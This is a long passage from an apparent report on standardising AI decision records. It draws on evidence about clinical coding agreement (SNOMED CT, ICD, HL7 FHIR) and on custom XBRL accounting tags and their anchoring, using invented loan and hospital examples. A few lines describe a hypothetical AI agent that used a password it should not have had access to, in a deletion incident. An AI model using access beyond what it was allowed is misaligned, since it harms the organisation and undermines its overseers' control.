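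Relationships link concepts and can define them. Cimino's influential 1998 paper, *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, gives the example of pneumococcal pneumonia, a kind of pneumonia caused by a particular bacterium. Pneumonia is located in the lung, so software can infer that pneumococcal pneumonia is too. According to SNOMED International's *Introduction to the SNOMED CT Editorial Guide*, a reasoning program uses such definitions to place concepts in the hierarchy and to test whether two expressions mean the same thing. It can do this only where the definitions are complete. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007) reports that 85% of SNOMED CT's active concepts lacked a full definition in 2006.

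When no single code is detailed enough, users can combine several, a method that SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* calls postcoordination. A doctor could record pneumonia in the lower part of the left lung by combining the code for pneumonia with a code for the location. Cimino points out that a later edition may add a single code for the same condition. Old and new records would then code the same condition in two ways, and a search for either would miss some patients unless the software treated the two as equivalent.

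The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has a different purpose, which the Australian Digital Health Agency's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) describes as comparing data on deaths and illness between countries and over time. For such statistics, each case should fall into exactly one category, so gout can have only one place in ICD even though it is both a kind of arthritis and a metabolic disorder. ICD-10 also ranks its chapters, so that a condition of pregnancy takes priority over an infection, and an infection over a disease of a particular organ. According to Oxford IHTM's *The ICD-11 Foundation and Linearization*, the newer ICD-11 has a statistical list of about 85,000 entries, each with a single parent.

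Each ICD code has only one parent, which makes cases easy to count but awkward to search. Someone who wants every case of heart disease has to look in at least 13 chapters of ICD-10. In SNOMED CT, a concept can have several parents, so the same person could follow the hierarchy down from "heart disease".

The designer of a "reason" field for loan refusals faces the same choice. In the invented case, both the age of the car and the short time with a bank account lowered the applicant's score. If the field accepts several codes, it describes the refusal better, but the percentages of refusals recorded under each reason will add up to more than 100. If it accepts only one, the bank needs a rule for choosing between the two reasons, and a regulator needs every other bank to use the same rule.

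### How "other" changes its meaning

ICD includes residual categories such as "other specified" because statisticians have to assign every death to a category. Cimino argued that medical vocabularies should reject codes for anything "not elsewhere classified". Such a code means whatever the rest of the list leaves out, so its meaning changes each time someone adds a code.

Suppose a bank refuses 500 car loans in a year and records the reason for each as "other", although it refused 200 of them because of the car's age. The regulator then adds a code for the age of the car. If the bank makes the same decisions the next year, "other" will fall from 500 to 300. Someone comparing the two years might conclude that the bank had become clearer about its reasons or had changed its lending policy. Nobody could correct the older figure from the codes alone, because the 200 refusals have the same code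 as the remaining 300.

SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a guide for people who write and edit its codes, bans "not elsewhere classified" for this reason. A coder who finds no exact match can use a broader code, which stays true when someone adds more specific ones beneath it. If the bank had recorded "problem with the collateral" for those 200 loans, adding the new code would not have changed what the old records meant.

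A ban on "other" codes does not help the coder much when no specific code fits. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues describe a text that mentions "classic Hodgkin lymphoma", for which SNOMED CT had no code. The coders had to choose between the broader disease and a guess at one of its subtypes, and two careful coders could easily differ. Anyone counting cases by category also needs a place for those that fit no specific code. For AI decision records, a reasonable compromise might be to allow "other" but store the version of the code list with every record, so that a reader can find out what "other" excluded when the record was made.

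Cimino also requires that a code never change its meaning, even when knowledge improves. Doctors once diagnosed "non-A-non-B hepatitis", which most people would now take to mean hepatitis C. But nobody can be sure that a patient given the older diagnosis in 1980 had hepatitis C, so the old code has to keep its original meaning. Categories for the behaviour of AI agents are much newer than categories of hepatitis and will probably change faster.

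### Why clinical terms are hard to standardize

Small vocabularies for one purpose are easy to write, and medicine had dozens of them by the late 1990s. Rector (1999), in *Clinical Terminology*, asked why nobody had yet shown a reusable vocabulary in widespread use. He gave ten reasons, and several apply to any attempt to record many kinds of case for many kinds of reader.

Each detail added to a list of codes multiplies the number of codes needed. Rector starts with two kinds of burn, thermal and chemical, and 200 places on the body, which makes 400 codes. Adding three depths and "unspecified" makes 1,600, and adding three extents and "unspecified" makes 6,400. Including how recent the burn is and whether it is infected brings the total to 76,800. Combining separate codes avoids this long list but leaves more choices to the coder.

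Another difficulty is that software needs fixed definitions, while people rely on convention. A literal definition of "heart valve" would include the foramen ovale, an opening in the heart that works as a valve, but most doctors expect a list of heart valves to contain only the four main ones. Rector also notes that "signs of heart disease" refers to a conventional list, which is shorter than the list of all possible signs.

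A code can also depend on information outside the sentence being coded. ICD has a category for cirrhosis of the liver without mention of alcohol, which a coder can use correctly only after checking the rest of the record for any such mention. Similarly, a coder who records "refused only because papers were missing" must know that there was no other reason.

A record's design and its list of codes can also contradict each other. A surgical record might have one field for the operation and another for its extent. If the list of operations includes "local mastectomy", someone can enter that in the first field and "radical" in the second. Each value is valid in its own field, so a program that checks the fields separately would accept both.

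More effort does not necessarily solve these problems. In the UK, forty groups of clinicians worked for several years on a definitive set of codes, but the resulting 250,000 to 500,000 terms still lacked enough clinical detail. Rector also doubted that complete agreement was possible or always necessary. Doctors in different countries have meant different things by "schizophrenia", for example. People who read each other's notes cope with small differences in meaning because they know when to check, but an overseer who uses a program to read a million codes can't do this.

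### How often coders chose the same codes

Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007), in *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, sent 319 pairs of questions and answers from the forms of 15 rare disease studies to three companies that sell coding services. The companies chose SNOMED CT codes for the main idea in each question and could combine codes. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues report that the companies agreed on the same concepts in 33% of cases. Andrews and colleagues found little agreement in meaning even under what they call a very liberal definition.

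Different codes might mean the same thing, and software should be able to detect this from SNOMED CT's definitions. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) tried this approach on codings that differed in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, but the data from the three companies still weren't acceptably comparable.

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues also describe a test by Chiang and colleagues, in which three physicians coded the same material with two different programs for searching SNOMED CT. All three agreed in 44% of cases with one program and 53% with the other. The physicians and the terminology were the same, so the program alone may explain the difference of nine percentage points. Two hospitals that use the same standard with different software could therefore report different figures for similar patients.

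Missing codes explain some of the disagreement. Hwang, Yu and colleagues (2006) had three physicians code eye conditions in five terminologies. Complete agreement ranged from 12% with LOINC, a standard best known for laboratory tests, to 44% with SNOMED CT. For concepts that a terminology had an adequate term for, complete agreement ranged from 33% to 64%. A complete list would have helped considerably, but the physicians would still have disagreed about at least a third of the concepts.

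The most detailed results come from ASSESS CT, a European project that examined whether SNOMED CT was suitable for use across the EU. Two people with medical training coded 20 short English extracts from patient records. Two coding experts then looked at their work and wrote a reference version. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues divided the extracts into 231 chunks, each a word or phrase with one clinical meaning, and compared the codes:

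| Result | Chunks |
|---|---|
| Both coders matched the reference | 50 |
| Only the first coder matched it | 39 |
| Only the second coder matched it | 50 |
| Neither matched it | 92 |

Both coders matched the reference exactly for 50 of 231 chunks, or 21.6%. They agreed with each other on 67 chunks, or 29%, including 17 of the 92 where neither matched the reference. The project did not let coders use SNOMED CT's formal rules for combining codes, because it was comparing several terminologies. People who knew those rules well might have done better, although the companies in Andrews and colleagues' test could combine codes and did not agree much more often.

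### Agreement by chance

Percentages can be misleading when a field has few values, because coders who guess will often agree. Many of these studies therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between coders with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. In an invented example, two radiologists label 100 scans as "urgent" or "not urgent". They both choose "not urgent" for 85 scans and "urgent" for 5, and they disagree about the other 10, so they agree 90% of the time. Only 20 of their 200 labels are "urgent", so two labels picked at random would differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.100 ÷ 0.181, or about 0.45. The radiologists agree mostly because urgent scans are rare, and they agree on only 5 of the 15 scans that either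 of them considered urgent.

Vikström and colleagues found that their two coders agreed 89% of the time about how well pairs of codes matched. Their score was only 0.49 after correcting for chance agreement, because both coders rated most pairs as complete matches.

In the ASSESS CT project, alpha was between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match, which is below the 0.8 that Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues take as the minimum for good agreement. Alpha's correction for chance agreement makes little difference when there are hundreds of thousands of codes, because chance agreement is so rare, but it could matter a great deal for the four risk levels in the Decision Event Schema or the yes-or-no field for a human override. For example, if 90% of decisions are low risk, reviewers could agree on most of them by chance, so a vendor's report of 90% agreement would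 be weak evidence that reviewers judge risk consistently.

### Why the coders disagreed

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in the ASSESS CT test into five groups. A chunk could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Times | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | A coder read "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin, but it stood for three cancer drugs |
| Gaps in the instructions | 38 | "Blood pressure" could be a finding or something to observe, and no rule said which to prefer |
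| Structure of SNOMED CT | 22 | "Former smoker" became "ex-smoker" for one coder and "smoker" plus "in the past" for the other |
| Similar wording of codes | 22 | "Worried" has the synonym "anxious cognitions", which is easy to confuse with "anxiety" |
| Language of the text | 9 | "The artery" meant a particular artery from earlier in the sentence |

Human issues account for 63% of the causes, but better coders might not solve most of the problem, since the three companies in the earlier test were already professionals. The category includes typing errors and a lack of specialist knowledge, but also codes that the coders did not find because the search program needed a special character. The researchers also worked out the causes without asking the coders, so they could not always distinguish carelessness from real doubt about the meaning.

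Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement that logical reasoning over SNOMED CT's definitions could resolve. "Ex-smoker" had no formal link to "smoker" or to the past, so a program could not tell that the two codings meant much the same. Andrews and colleagues also failed to reconcile the companies' codes by software. A formal ontology could help overseers merge different codings of one case, but only if its definitions are complete enough to connect them.

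### What raises agreement

Coders agree more often if they can see what others chose. Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018), in *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, gave six final-year medical students 602 items to code. Three students coded the free-text entry criteria of clinical trials, and three coded structured forms that hospitals fill in for quality checks. They used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which was new to all of them. It combines SNOMED CT, ICD and other vocabularies and contains more than 3 million concepts, some of them near duplicates.

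Halfway through, each student had an hour of training and began to use a coding tool. The tool searched more than 300,000 items that other people had coded and suggested the codes they had most often chosen for similar text. Coding took no longer with the tool. The table shows alpha before and after.

| Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text criteria, all items | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Free-text criteria, single codes | 0.64 | 0.78 |
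| Free-text criteria, combined codes | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Structured forms, all items | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Structured forms, single codes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Structured forms, combined codes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Agreement on combined codes hardly improved. Much of the gain in the free-text criteria came from the students using single codes more often. All three used a single code for 20 of 142 criteria before the training and for 67 of 150 afterwards. Before the training, they had often coded a long sentence almost word by word, and each additional code was another chance to differ. The contrast between single and combined codes is somewhat exaggerated, because an item counted as combined if even one student used more than one code. Disagreements about whether to combine codes therefore always lowered the score for combined codes.

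The study had no control group, so practice may explain part of the gain. Varghese and colleagues also deliberately measured only agreement, not correctness. A tool that shows earlier choices would spread a common mistake as readily as a good code. If banks saw that most others chose "insufficient credit history", they might all choose it too, even when it was the wrong reason, and the regulator's records would be consistent but inaccurate.

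Written rules also improve agreement. Vikström and colleagues matched the 972 categories of a Swedish version of ICD-10 for primary care to SNOMED CT. Two of the researchers coded the categories independently, in three batches, and agreed on new rules between batches. One rule was to look at the codes above and below a candidate before choosing it. They chose the same code for 69% of the first batch and 83% of the last. The last batch had fewer of the harder categories, those that group several ICD codes, but this accounts for only about one percentage point of the increase.

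These results are much better than those for clinical text, partly because the coders worked from a clean list of categories instead of a doctor's shorthand and had written the rules themselves. A bank clerk who receives a rulebook from a regulator might apply it less consistently.

Agreement was lowest, at 23%, for the ICD chapter on reasons for contact with health services. The coders could not tell whether one category, "Person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", described the person or the visit, which are separate concepts in SNOMED CT. This chapter is probably the closest that ICD comes to the "reason" field of a decision record, because it describes why something happened in an organisation rather than what is wrong with a patient.

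The evidence that shorter lists of broader codes would fix the problem is mixed. *Coding of procedures documented by general practitioners in Swedish primary care* found that SNOMED CT covered far more of what doctors did than a coarser national list, but that choosing between SNOMED CT's similar codes was difficult and slow. The national list's general categories did not raise the same doubts. However, Hwang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between terminologies once they left out concepts without an adequate term. A short list will make coding quicker, but whether it makes coders agree probably depends on how clearly its categories differ.

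### What a mapping loses

Organisations that already have their own codes can map them to a common scheme instead of coding every case again. When Vikström and colleagues mapped ICD categories to SNOMED CT, they judged more than 85% of their matches to be complete. They had most trouble with categories that exist only because ICD is a closed list. For example, "Other specified general symptoms and signs" has no proper counterpart in SNOMED CT, because its meaning depends on which symptoms ICD lists elsewhere. Some ICD categories also combine several conditions, such as "Somnolence, stupor and coma", and a mapping cannot recover which of the three a patient had.

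The loss can be much larger when a detailed list meets a general one. Block, Currie and colleagues (2019), in *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, mapped 187 codes for the work of community nurses to a draft classification that the World Health Organization was writing for reports on all health care. Two coders first worked alone and agreed on 47% of the codes. They then discussed every difference until they agreed on a single result:

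| Match in the general classification | Nursing codes |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 42 |
| Broader | 100 |
| Narrower | 9 |
| None | 36 |

Only 42 of the 187 codes kept their meaning. The specific code "Administering vaccine" was mapped to a residual category, "Other immunization, not elsewhere classified". "Supporting dignified dying" and "Teaching infant massage" had no match. A health ministry that saw only the general codes would have had no record of that work, even if the nurses had documented it perfectly.

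The classification was still a draft, and what was missing could still be added. But the same loss could easily occur with a hospital's or a bank's codes if overseers mapped them to one list for all sectors. The loss would also be uneven, because kinds of work that the people who wrote the list knew well would still appear in the statistics, and others would disappear.

A few experts can discuss each mapping rule once, as Block and colleagues' coders did, whereas discussing every case would be far too expensive. But a bad rule repeats the same mistake in every record it translates, while some of the mistakes clerks make by choosing codes inconsistently may cancel out in a large count. A regulator who relies on mappings should therefore keep the original codes, so that someone can fix a bad rule and run the translation again.

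### Coding by machine

Software can now do much of this coding. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (2025) compared human coders with automated coding on lists of diagnoses from hospital outpatient letters. The human coders came closer to the reference codes, but a panel of clinicians considered the automated codes acceptable in about 90% of cases. Both the people and the software did worse when one description covered several separate findings, much as the medical students did when they had to combine codes.

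The gap between those two measures matters when testing a language model as a coder. If several codes are acceptable for the same text, a strict comparison with one reference makes the model look worse than it is. But if the software at two hospitals chooses different acceptable codes for the same text, an overseer still cannot compare their counts.

Using the same model everywhere would reduce this problem and remove differences between clerks, but it would not show that the codes are right. A program that misreads "MVT" as a multivitamin in every letter is consistent but wrong. Language models may also give different answers on repeated runs or after an update. Anyone who uses one to code decisions should therefore measure separately how often it repeats its choice and how often independent people support that choice.

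Disagreement between people also limits what such a test can show. In the earlier example, an investigator has two people and a language model read 50 stored sessions and work out where an agent found its passwords. If the two people agree on only 30 sessions, the model can match both of them on at most 30. A score of 60% could mean that the model is as good as possible or that the categories are too vague. The investigator has to look at the other 20 sessions to find out, and may need to rewrite the categories before coding the remaining 1,950.

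### Which fields of a decision record depend on a coder

Many fields of an AI decision record need no human coder, which is the biggest difference from clinical coding. The hospital's software can enter the time of the ranking, the version of the program and the score of 0.12. These values can still be ambiguous, as when two banks' timestamps refer to different events, but they will not vary with the person keeping the record.

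Other fields need judgement to varying degrees:

| Field | How someone or something fills it | Where records could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the loan refusal | A calculation from the scoring model | The account or the car, depending on the method |
| Reason the agent used the password | A person or model reads the log | It misread the instruction; it had access it should not have had |
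| Harm from the late scan | A clinician reviews the patient's course | Delayed treatment; lasting injury; no known effect |
| Risk level of the ranking program | Hospital staff choose from a list | Low, because a radiologist sees every scan; high, because some wait for days |

The loan is the easiest of these cases because, once a regulator has fixed the method, every bank with the same model and data will get the same result. In the deletion case, both reasons in the table are true, and they point to different remedies. One investigator might blame the agent and another the company's security, just as one coder chose "ex-smoker" and the other "smoker" plus "in the past". A rule could set which cause to enter first, as ICD does for its chapters, or the field could allow both.

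The clinical figures are probably too pessimistic for fields like these in one way, because a list of five harms leaves less room for disagreement than 300,000 codes. They may also be too optimistic in another way. Rector thought a shared clinical terminology was feasible partly because Western doctors broadly agree on anatomy and on how diseases work, but bank staff, clinicians and software engineers have no comparable agreement about harm or risk. A bank might call a wrongly refused loan a serious harm, while a hospital using the same scale might reserve "serious" for permanent injury.

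The PocketOS entry under "Real estate" suggests that AI incident monitors already have this problem, but one odd entry cannot show how often it happens. The designers of an AI schema could measure this with a small trial before making a field compulsory. They could ask people from several sectors to record the same 100 cases, drawn from all of those sectors, then publish alpha for every field and rewrite or drop the fields with low scores.

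Some judgements can also be replaced with questions of fact. People may disagree about whether human oversight was adequate, but the hospital's log shows whether a radiologist opened the scan within 24 hours. The factual question covers less, and a hospital could satisfy it even if its radiologists only glanced at each scan. Where a judgement is unavoidable, an auditor needs the full record to check the code.

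## Whether local extensions break up a standard

Clinical coders often disagree even when they choose from the same list. If each organisation can also add its own codes, even careful, consistent staff may produce records that nobody can compare with another organisation's. Health care and company accounting have long experience with such extensions, which have made records harder to compare in both fields. But people have kept using the standards, partly because they could extend them.

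### How three lenders' records drift apart

The sample refusal form for US lenders includes the reason "Unable to verify income". A single list of reasons for all sectors would probably be less specific. Suppose its closest code is `information_not_verified`, which covers any fact the organisation could not confirm. Suppose also that three lenders each refuse 1,000 loans in a year.

At lender A, an applicant's employer does not confirm his salary. The standard code for unconfirmed information would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn from it what to fix, so the lender adds `a:income_unverified`. Lender B has the same problem and, without having seen A's code, adds `b:no_proof_of_earnings`, which it uses only when an applicant sends no payslips. Lender C adds `c:income_or_job_unconfirmed`. All three still use the standard code for other information they could not confirm, such as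 an address.

| Lender | Refusals with the standard code | Refusals with the lender's own code | What the lender's own code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 120 | Income not confirmed, for any reason |
| B | 30 | 90 | No payslips sent |
| C | 20 | 150 | Income or employment not confirmed |

The regulator's software checks that every refusal has a reason and that every added code starts with the lender's prefix. All 3,000 records pass. The regulator then searches for the standard code and finds 90 refusals, or 3%. In fact, 450 refusals, or 15%, were for unconfirmed information, but the software cannot match the three added codes to the standard one.

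Someone who finds the three codes by hand can correct that figure but still can't tell how many refusals were about income, because B's staff put doubtful payslips under the standard code and C's code includes people whose income was fine but whose job was in doubt.

### New information and duplicate codes

Lender A's code adds information because it separates refusals over income from refusals over an address, which would otherwise share a code. If the standard had already contained a code for unverified income, A's code would have duplicated it, making records harder to compare without adding information.

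The best data on duplicate extensions come from company accounts. Listed companies in the US must label the figures in their accounts with codes called tags, in the XBRL format (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A company can create a custom tag (an extension) only if the standard list has no appropriate tag. Using a different name for an item is not a good enough reason. *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014), from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, gives the example of a company that reports "gross margin". The company should use the standard tag for "gross profit" because the two terms have the same definition.

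*Flex or Break?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2011) analysed extensions in filings from April 2009 to June 2010, when only the largest companies had to use the format. It found that 40% were unnecessary because a standard tag with the same meaning existed. Another 21% combined or split standard tags, and 30% introduced new concepts, though many of these were variants of existing ones.

Some extensions combine standard tags. Matherne and Wood's *Analysis of ESDs and ESD use cases in XBRL* describes companies that report "prepaid expenses and deposits" as one figure, although the standard list has a tag for each. The custom tag is accurate, but nobody can split the figure unless the company reports the two parts elsewhere.

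Companies created many duplicate tags even though unnecessary custom tags were already banned, so a ban alone does little. Software can easily check that a tag has a label and a creator, but deciding whether two tags mean the same thing takes knowledge of accounting, or of lending in the case of loan refusals.

### Local versions in health care

HL7 version 2, which dates from the late 1980s, sends health data as lines of text. Each line starts with a three-letter code, such as PID for the patient's identity. Hospitals can also define their own lines, called Z-segments, whose codes begin with Z. One hospital might use ZRK for the urgency score from its scan-ranking program, while another uses it for a patient's risk of falling. The message doesn't define these lines, so the receiving hospital has to get the sender's documentation and program each connection separately. Version 2 still became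 the most widely used format for messages within hospitals. A hospital could adopt it without waiting for a committee to approve every field it needed.

With Version 3, HL7 tried to cover everything in the standard itself. It derived all messages from one Reference Information Model, which resembles an upper ontology and consists mainly of acts, the people and things involved in them, the roles they play, and the links between these. A doctor's order for a chest scan and the scan itself are both acts, and a separate code shows whether an act is a request or has already happened.

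Programmers had to learn this model, and several layers of restrictions on it, to understand a single message. The messages were also incompatible with version 2, so hospitals whose connections already worked had little reason to pay for new ones. The main users were national programmes in countries such as England, Canada and the Netherlands, and even they wrote their own versions. A related format for clinical documents spread much further. It requires text that people can read and leaves much of the coding optional.

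FHIR makes local additions easier to look up but has not made them rarer. National bodies in the US, the UK, Australia and elsewhere have published their own base profiles. The US patient profile has extensions for race and ethnicity that use US government categories, while the UK profile has an extension that uses British categories. Software that supports only the base standard can compare patients' dates of birth across the two countries but not their ethnic groups. Banning these extensions would not help, because the two countries classify people differently.

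SNOMED CT controls its national versions more tightly. A country's edition contains the whole international edition plus the country's own concepts. Each added code includes a number that identifies the organisation responsible, so two countries cannot issue the same code by accident. The country must also place each new concept beneath an existing one. A foreign hospital can therefore treat an unfamiliar code as a type of a concept it already knows, but only if it has a copy of the national edition.

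National versions of ICD often build this link into the code. The US version has about 70,000 codes, roughly five times as many as the international ICD-10. Its code S52.521A means a particular kind of fracture at the lower end of the right radius, a bone in the forearm, at the first stage of treatment. If a statistician shortens the code to S52.5, it becomes the international code for any fracture at the lower end of the radius. The international comparison loses the detail but is still correct, as long as the national version has not changed the meaning of the broader category.

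### How common custom tags are in US accounts

The SEC has tracked custom tags for more than a decade. Among all companies that follow US accounting rules, they fell from 20% of tags in 2014 to 17% in 2019, according to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024). The table shows the average rates by company size. "Large accelerated" companies have publicly held shares worth at least $700 million, and the other two groups are smaller.

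| Company group | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated | 20% | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Accelerated | 19% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Non-accelerated | 23% | 22% | 18% | 17% | 21% |

The rate for smaller reporting companies, a fourth category that now overlaps with the others, rose from 16% in 2018 to 19% in 2020. Rates rose in every group in 2020, perhaps partly because companies had to report unusual items during the pandemic.

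XBRL US (2025), a group that promotes the format, reports from the SEC's analysis of 2022 to 2024 that the overall rate of custom tags was 18% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Large accelerated and accelerated companies had the lowest rates, at 16%. The SEC began counting text-related tags in its analysis for 2021, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, ten years of practice and a growing list of standard tags do not seem to have reduced custom tags by much.

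Custom tags are much more common in footnotes, where companies explain the figures in their main statements. The SEC's *IFRS* (2024) reports that custom tags made up 9% of the tags in US companies' main statements in 2017, about half the rate for whole filings that year. For foreign companies that file in the US under international accounting rules, the rate in 2022 was 21% for the statements alone and 42% with the notes included. A similar pattern seems likely in decision records, with more custom tags for the reasons for a refusal than for times and outcomes.

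Even a 17% rate of custom tags can disrupt comparisons across many companies. If each company independently has a 17% chance of using a custom tag for a particular item, the chance that all ten companies in a comparison use the standard tag is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. The chance should be far higher for common items such as revenue, but companies sometimes use custom tags for those too. Rouen (2014), in *One step backward for corporate accountability*, reported that Exxon Mobil used a custom tag for "Total revenue and other income", while Chevron used a standard tag for a line with the same name. A search for oil companies' revenue by the standard tag would have missed Exxon.

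Extensions are also unevenly spread. In a 2013 sample, the SEC found that 96% of the companies with more than half custom tags were smaller than large accelerated filers. It had expected smaller companies to need fewer custom tags because their accounts are simpler. Their software was probably part of the cause, since three outside providers served 64% of the smaller companies with high rates of custom tags. Larger companies with high rates generally had good reasons for their custom tags, and often adapted the wording of a similar standard tag to show the difference.

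The SEC left real estate and insurance companies out of that sample because they consistently use custom tags at above-average rates. These companies follow the same accounting rules as other industries, but the standard list of tags evidently fits them less well. A single list of reasons for decisions about both bank loans and hospital scans would have to cover a much wider range.

### Whether extensions help or hurt readers

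Several researchers have used financial analysts' earnings forecasts to test whether custom tags, or extensions, make companies' accounts less useful. Johnston (2020), in *Extended XBRL Tags and Financial Analysts' Forecast Error and Dispersion*, found that analysts made smaller forecast errors and disagreed less about companies that used more extensions. Extensions in the footnotes accounted for this result. Extensions in the main statements were associated with slightly larger errors and more disagreement.

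A simple comparison could be misleading because a complicated company may both need more extensions and be harder to forecast. Johnston addressed this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on differences in extension use unrelated to how predictable a company is. The method's reliability depends on how well the researcher chooses those differences.

By contrast, Felo, Kim and Lim (2018) found in *Can XBRL Detailed Tagging of Footnotes Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment?* that analysts' forecast errors and disagreement fell, and more analysts followed the companies, after the SEC required detailed footnote tags. But these improvements were less likely where companies used custom footnote tags. Rouen's own research linked heavier use of extensions to larger forecast errors and less agreement between analysts. He also found that companies with extensions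 were more likely to have performed poorly, and suspected that some were hiding bad results.

These findings conflict, and it is hard to say which is right. Custom footnote tags might give useful detail to an analyst who knows a company well but get in the way of one who relies on software. A forecast is about one company's earnings, while an overseer often wants to compare many organisations. A code that mentions income helps an applicant understand a refusal even if only one lender uses it, but it doesn't help a regulator count refusals across lenders. Johnston's result for the main statements is probably more relevant to that regulator, because people most often compare those figures between companies.

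### Anchoring extensions to standard codes

European rules allow extensions but require companies to link most of them to the standard list. The link is called an anchor. European Commission's *Marking up and filing rules* (2019) sets out the procedure for company accounts:

1. The company looks for the standard tag with the closest accounting meaning. If several seem to fit, it should choose the narrowest.
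2. If even the closest tag would misrepresent the figure, the company creates an extension, which must not duplicate a standard tag.
3. In the main statements, the company anchors the extension to the standard tag with the closest wider meaning.
4. The company may also anchor it to narrower standard tags. If the extension combines several standard tags, the company must anchor it to each of them, except any that are insignificant.

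*Structured digital reporting* (2025), from the UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, gives the example of an extension for "Medium-term provisions and other related liabilities". The extension is anchored to a wider item, "non-current liabilities", and to two narrower ones, non-current provisions and other non-current liabilities. Software can use these links to identify what kind of item the extension is and what it contains, even if it has not processed the extension before.

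In the lending example, a similar rule would require A, B and C to anchor their codes to `information_not_verified`. The regulator's software could then follow the anchors and count 160 refusals for unconfirmed information at lender A, 120 at B and 170 at C. The total would be the correct 450 (15%) instead of 90, and each applicant would still get the more specific reason.

The software still cannot count refusals over income, because each added code is identified only as a kind of `information_not_verified`. If the standard also had a code for unverified employment, C would have to anchor its combined code to that one as well. The regulator would then learn that C's 150 refusals include some over employment, but not how many.

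Anchors only help if organisations choose them well. If lender C anchored its code to `other`, a program that checks only whether an anchor exists would accept it, but the regulator's total would fall to 300, or 10%. The same thing happens in company accounts. The FRC's *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026), based partly on a detailed review of 30 UK companies' reports, found that companies generally anchor their extensions, but often to tags that are too broad. Some had anchored long-term assets to tags for short-term ones. The FRC also found more duplicates, including one company's tag for "Management fees", although the standard list already had "Portfolio and other management fee income".

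The duty to anchor also has exceptions. Companies do not have to anchor an extension for a subtotal of other items in the same statement. XBRL International, which develops the format, says they also don't have to anchor detailed extensions they choose to add in the notes. In the US, the companies with the highest custom tag rates had most of their custom tags in the footnotes. If lenders had to anchor outcomes but not reasons, the regulator's search would be no better than before.

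Extensions made up about 14% of the tags used by the 100 largest companies on the London market in the FRC's 2025 review, down from 15% in 2023. This small drop is weak evidence for anchoring, since the FRC was also telling companies about unnecessary extensions. The better argument for anchoring is that it makes the remaining extensions easier to use.

### Registries and additions to the core

A registry is a public list where people can look for an extension before creating one. For example, HL7 publishes a shared collection of FHIR extensions. If the lenders had used a registry, B's staff might have found A's code and adopted it. But a registry only helps people who search it. The standard list of accounting tags was public, and 40% of the early extensions still duplicated a tag on it.

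Software could search for existing codes. Matherne and Wood assumed that language processing was not good enough for programs to rely on the labels of extensions, but language models have made this much less of an obstacle. When someone at lender B types "no proof of earnings", a model could suggest lender A's code and the closest standard one. It could not tell from the label that B's staff put doubtful payslips under another code, so lenders would still need to write definitions.

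The people who maintain a standard can also move popular extensions into its core. XBRL International's *Enhancing Comparability with Anchoring* (2024) describes how anchors make such extensions easier to find. Analysts collect all the extensions and group them by anchor, then by similar labels. They remove any that duplicate a standard tag, appear in a newer version of the list or conflict with accounting rules, and the rest are candidates for the core.

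In about 3,100 European reports from 2021, more than 900 extensions had "Equity" as their wider anchor. Grouping these by label showed that several companies had created tags for "hybrid capital". The method works less well for cash flows, because the usual anchors there are so general that they group unrelated extensions together.

If the lending regulator did the same, it would find three codes under `information_not_verified`. After reading their definitions, it might add `income_unverified` and `employment_unverified` to the core. Lender A could switch to `income_unverified` straight away. Lender B could keep its code for missing payslips and anchor it to the new income code. Lender C would have to start recording income and employment separately, and its 150 older refusals would stay combined unless it had kept enough of each application to recode them.

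Each change to the core also means that organisations use different versions for a time. Agence Europe's *ESMA publishes ‘XBRL’ taxonomy files in ‘European Single Electronic Format’* (2026) reports that the EU's latest list of accounting tags lets companies choose between an old accounting standard and its replacement. While both standards are in use, someone comparing two companies may need a mapping between them.

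A regulator can also influence the number of extensions through its instructions for choosing a code. Matherne and Wood expect more extensions if companies must find the most specific match, and fewer if they may use a broader tag. A rule favouring broad codes would have led all three lenders to use `information_not_verified`. The regulator could then have counted all 450 refusals without any anchors, but nobody would have known which ones involved income.

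### Checking what organisations add

All of these remedies need someone to read the extensions. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) found that US companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies with excessive custom tags were more likely to receive letters from the SEC about their accounts. After this scrutiny, they used a smaller share of custom tags, and the custom tags that the SEC had reviewed made the reports more informative for investors. Review seems to remove poor extensions and keep useful ones. However, the SEC did not choose companies at random, so other changes at those companies may explain part of the improvement.

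Regulators of AI decisions would have far more records to handle, but they would need to review each added code only once. They could start with the vendors of logging software. In the SEC's 2013 sample, a single provider served a third of the companies with high custom tag rates. If one vendor supplied the same poorly chosen refusal codes to hundreds of banks, correcting the vendor's default list would fix more records than writing to each bank.

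## What happened when the EU imposed one schema on moderation decisions

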